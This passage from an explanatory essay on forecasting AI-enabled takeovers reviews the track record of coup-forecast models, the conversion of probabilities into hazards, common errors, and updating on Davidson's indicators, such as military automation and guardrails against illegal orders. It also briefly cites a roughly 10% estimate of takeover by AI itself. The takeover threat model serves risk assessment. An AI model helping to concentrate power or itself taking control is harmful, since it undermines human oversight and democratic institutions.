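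These scores are uncertain. With eight events, the 0.839 has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, using a standard formula. Luck can also affect which model looks best. When Beger and colleagues converted their test to yearly data, the combined forecast identified four of the eight changes. The protest model alone identified seven, although it had less than 1% of the weight in the combined forecast.

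### Whether the probabilities are the right size

Both scores depend only on how countries are ranked, so halving every probability would leave them unchanged. But the conversion to a takeover forecast depends on the size of the hazard, and the only way to test that is to compare predicted totals with actual totals.

Ward and Beger expected about five attempts worldwide in 2017. They warned that this was probably too high, because their models relied on data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, while the recent average was two to four.

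CoupCast, a project that estimates each national leader's risk month by month, put the chance of at least one coup in 2018 at 88%. No coup happened, according to The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* That forecast implies about 2.1 expected coups and a 12% chance of none, so one year without a coup is little evidence against the model. CoupCast later correctly predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that CoupCast was trained on only about 600 positive cases, and that the head of the nonprofit that ran it came to doubt whether its forecasts could influence policy. Jonathan Powell, co-author of the Powell and Thyne dataset, now directs CoupCast.

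A single success is equally weak evidence. When Thailand's army seized power in May 2014, the country was fourth on Beger and colleagues' list for April to September, as *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014) noted that day. A later version of the list ranks Thailand fifth, with a probability of 6%. The average country's six-month risk was about 1%, so the coup favours the model over a flat average by about six to one, but that ratio leaves out the high-risk countries where nothing happened.

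Crowds of human forecasters face the same difficulty. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?* (2024) drew forecasts from 95 people. They gave a 53% chance in September 2024, and no coup occurred in the following six months. Their forecast had fallen to 28% by the time an elite army unit took power in Madagascar in October 2025. A forecast of 50% both times would have scored better.

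The crowd's 28% chance of a successful coup within six months converts to a hazard of 0.66 a year. Africa averaged one successful coup a year in the 2010s and nearly three a year from 2021 to 2023, so the crowd erred by treating a quiet spell as a return to a rate lower than that of the 2010s.

A model can also lose accuracy as the world changes. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested a well-known model of political instability. Its predictive power had peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years its creators used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. A model that predicted well in the last decade may therefore predict poorly in the next, even without AI.

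The record is weaker still for rich democracies. Ward and Beger gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt in 2017, more than almost any other developed democracy, because some of their models responded to its infant mortality. The country's own history is only weak evidence against this estimate, since even at 2% a year there would be a 32% chance of no attempts between 1960 and 2016.

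Coup forecasts also omit most executive takeovers. Two other projects are better suited to a US baseline. *Varieties of Forecasts*, from the V-Dem institute, estimates the risk of a substantial move towards authoritarian rule within two years for 169 countries. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* makes separate monthly forecasts for coups and self-coups, using more than 230 years of data.

Where forecasters rely on expert opinion instead, they should expect some pessimism. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that, in four waves of surveys about negative events in American democracy, experts gave an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of the events happened. In October 2024 the figures were 44% and 11%. Multiplying the odds by about a third corrects the overall bias and would turn an expert's 25% into 10%. I would not apply that correction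 mechanically to a 4% forecast, because the surveys mostly don't show how experts judge very rare events.

Outcomes will not accumulate fast enough to test the part of the forecast about AI in time. Suppose AI raised the annual risk of breakdown in rich democracies from 0.07% to 0.7%. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher rate would take about 430 country-years without a breakdown, or 17 years across 25 countries.

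### Checking the numbers against one another

One useful check is to ask for the probability of a takeover within 2, 5, 10 and 30 years and work out the hazard in each interval. Convert each probability to a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), subtract the one before, and divide by the years between them. Here are two invented forecasters:

| Period | Forecaster A | A's hazard per year since the previous date | Forecaster B | B's hazard per year since the previous date |
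|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 0.50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 5 years | 6% | 1.7% | 4% | 0.35% |
| 10 years | 8% | 0.43% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 30 years | 10% | 0.11% | 11% | 0.06% |

Any set of probabilities that never falls as the period lengthens will fit some hazard path, but the forecaster may not believe in that path. A's numbers imply a period of elevated risk that starts in about two years and is mostly over by year five. B's imply elevated risk now, a lull, another rise, and then two decades in which the risk is slightly below the 0.07% historical baseline. B probably answered the four questions separately, though there could be a reason for each of those changes.

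The final probability should also match the forecaster's beliefs about AI. The earlier weighted average of 4.2% implies a hazard multiplier of about 12, since the risk without AI is 0.35%. If a forecaster arrives at 4.2% but thinks AI will only triple the historical risk, their answer should be about 1%, unless they also allow for a new route to power or a break with the past.

This comparison works only if both figures cover the same period. Davidson's 2% for the United States without AI covers 30 years, which is 0.34% over five, so a five-year forecast of 4.2% implies a multiplier of about 13. Mistaking the 2% for a five-year figure would give a multiplier of about 2, and a reader might conclude that the forecast was cautious about AI's effect.

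Related forecasts should be consistent with each other too. Davidson told AXRP that his rough probability of a takeover by AI itself was also about 10%. If each 10% is the chance that the event comes first, the chance of either is 20% and the chance of neither is 80%. A forecaster who finds 80% too optimistic would need to raise at least one of the two estimates.

### Common errors

Each of these errors leaves a trace in the numbers:

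| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating attempts as successes | The rate predicts too many successful coups worldwide | 4.1% a year in about 160 countries predicts 6.6 a year, but Powell and Thyne's list averages 3.3 |
| Adding annual probabilities | Doubling the window exactly doubles the answer, even at high risk | A 20% chance each year gives 100% over five years instead of 67% |
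| Mixing conditional and calendar-date figures | A forecast "by 2050" stays the same if AI progress stalls | 10% if the window opens becomes "10% by 2050", when a 60% chance of opening makes it 6% at most |
| Using a global average for a rich democracy | The rate predicts many breakdowns among similar countries | 1.2% a year over 750 country-years predicts nine, but Treisman found none above about $26,000 in income per person |
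| Counting AI twice | The implied multiplier is far above the one the forecaster believes in | Multiplying a 3% post-break hazard by ten gives 78% over five years instead of 14% |

These errors can offset one another, so a total that looks sensible may still contain them. Counting attempts instead of successes roughly doubles a small estimate. If the forecaster then multiplies by a 60% chance that the window opens, but reports the result as the risk *given* that it opens, the answer is only about 20% too high. The mistake would become obvious later, when the window opened and the forecaster tried to update.

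### Updating on Davidson's indicators

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson listed signs that an AI-enabled coup was becoming more likely, though he said he didn't have an amazing answer. They are more useful if the forecaster decides in advance which input each one should change:

| Indicator | Input to change | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading AI project and its rivals, including open-source models | Chance of a single decisive opportunity | A wider gap raises it |
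| Revenue and value of individual AI companies | Added hazard for company-led takeovers | More concentration raises it |
| Sharing of strategic AI with political parties and other institutions | Chance that an attempt succeeds | More sharing lowers it |
| Automation of the military and government | Opening date of the window and chance of a break | More automation brings the window forward and makes a break more likely |
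| Guardrails against illegal orders | Multiplier for executive takeovers | Stronger guardrails lower it |
| What Congress and the courts can see of how companies and officials use dangerous AI | Number of attempts | More transparency lowers it |
| Fair elections, press freedom and other constraints on the executive | Baseline for executive takeovers | Weaker constraints raise it |

The last row should not automatically change the coup baseline. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* found that countries with stronger judicial constraints on the executive had a higher risk of coups. This is only an association, but it is a reason to keep executive takeovers and coups separate. If a president weakened the courts, the forecaster would raise the hazard of an executive takeover and leave the coup hazard unchanged.

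Some events move indicators in opposite directions. If the US government merged the leading AI projects into one, the gap between that project and its rivals would grow. But Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup, because companies and the president face so few constraints now. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still. The forecaster would have to look at the merged project's rules before deciding whether to raise the total.

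To decide how far to move an input, a forecaster can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that AI causes a break at the start of the window, and the five-year risk was 13.9% after a break and 0.35% without one, which gives an overall risk of 4.4%. Suppose the forecaster thinks the army has a 60% chance of putting an automated combat unit under one official's sole command within a year if there has been a break, and a 20% chance if there hasn't. The likelihood ratio for that event is 3.

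1. The odds of a break start at 30 to 70, or 0.43.
2. If the army does it, multiply by 3. The odds become 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.
3. The five-year risk becomes 0.56 × 13.9% + 0.44 × 0.35%, or **8.0%**.

If the year passes and the army has not done it, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half. The chance of a break falls to 18% and the risk to 2.7%. (Both results keep the full five years ahead, to isolate the effect of the evidence. In practice, the forecaster would also remove the year that has passed.)

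The two updated estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, should average to the original forecast. The forecaster's numbers imply a 32% chance of the event, and 0.32 × 8.0% + 0.68 × 2.7% is 4.4%, which matches the original forecast. Someone who expects to raise the estimate whether or not the event happens should raise it now.

Two signs often have the same cause. If a second sign also had a ratio of 3 and was independent of the first, given whether there had been a break, the chance of a break would rise to 79% and the risk to 11%. But if the second sign is that Congress can't find out what orders the automated unit has, the same official could have arranged both, so the second may add very little. The forecaster should ask how surprising the second sign would be to someone who already knew about the first.

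Forecasters can ask questions about the indicators that resolve every year, such as whether a US combat battalion will operate without human soldiers by the end of 2028, or whether any AI company will hold a lead of more than a year. If they write down their likelihood ratios before the questions resolve, others can check whether they used those ratios to update their forecasts.
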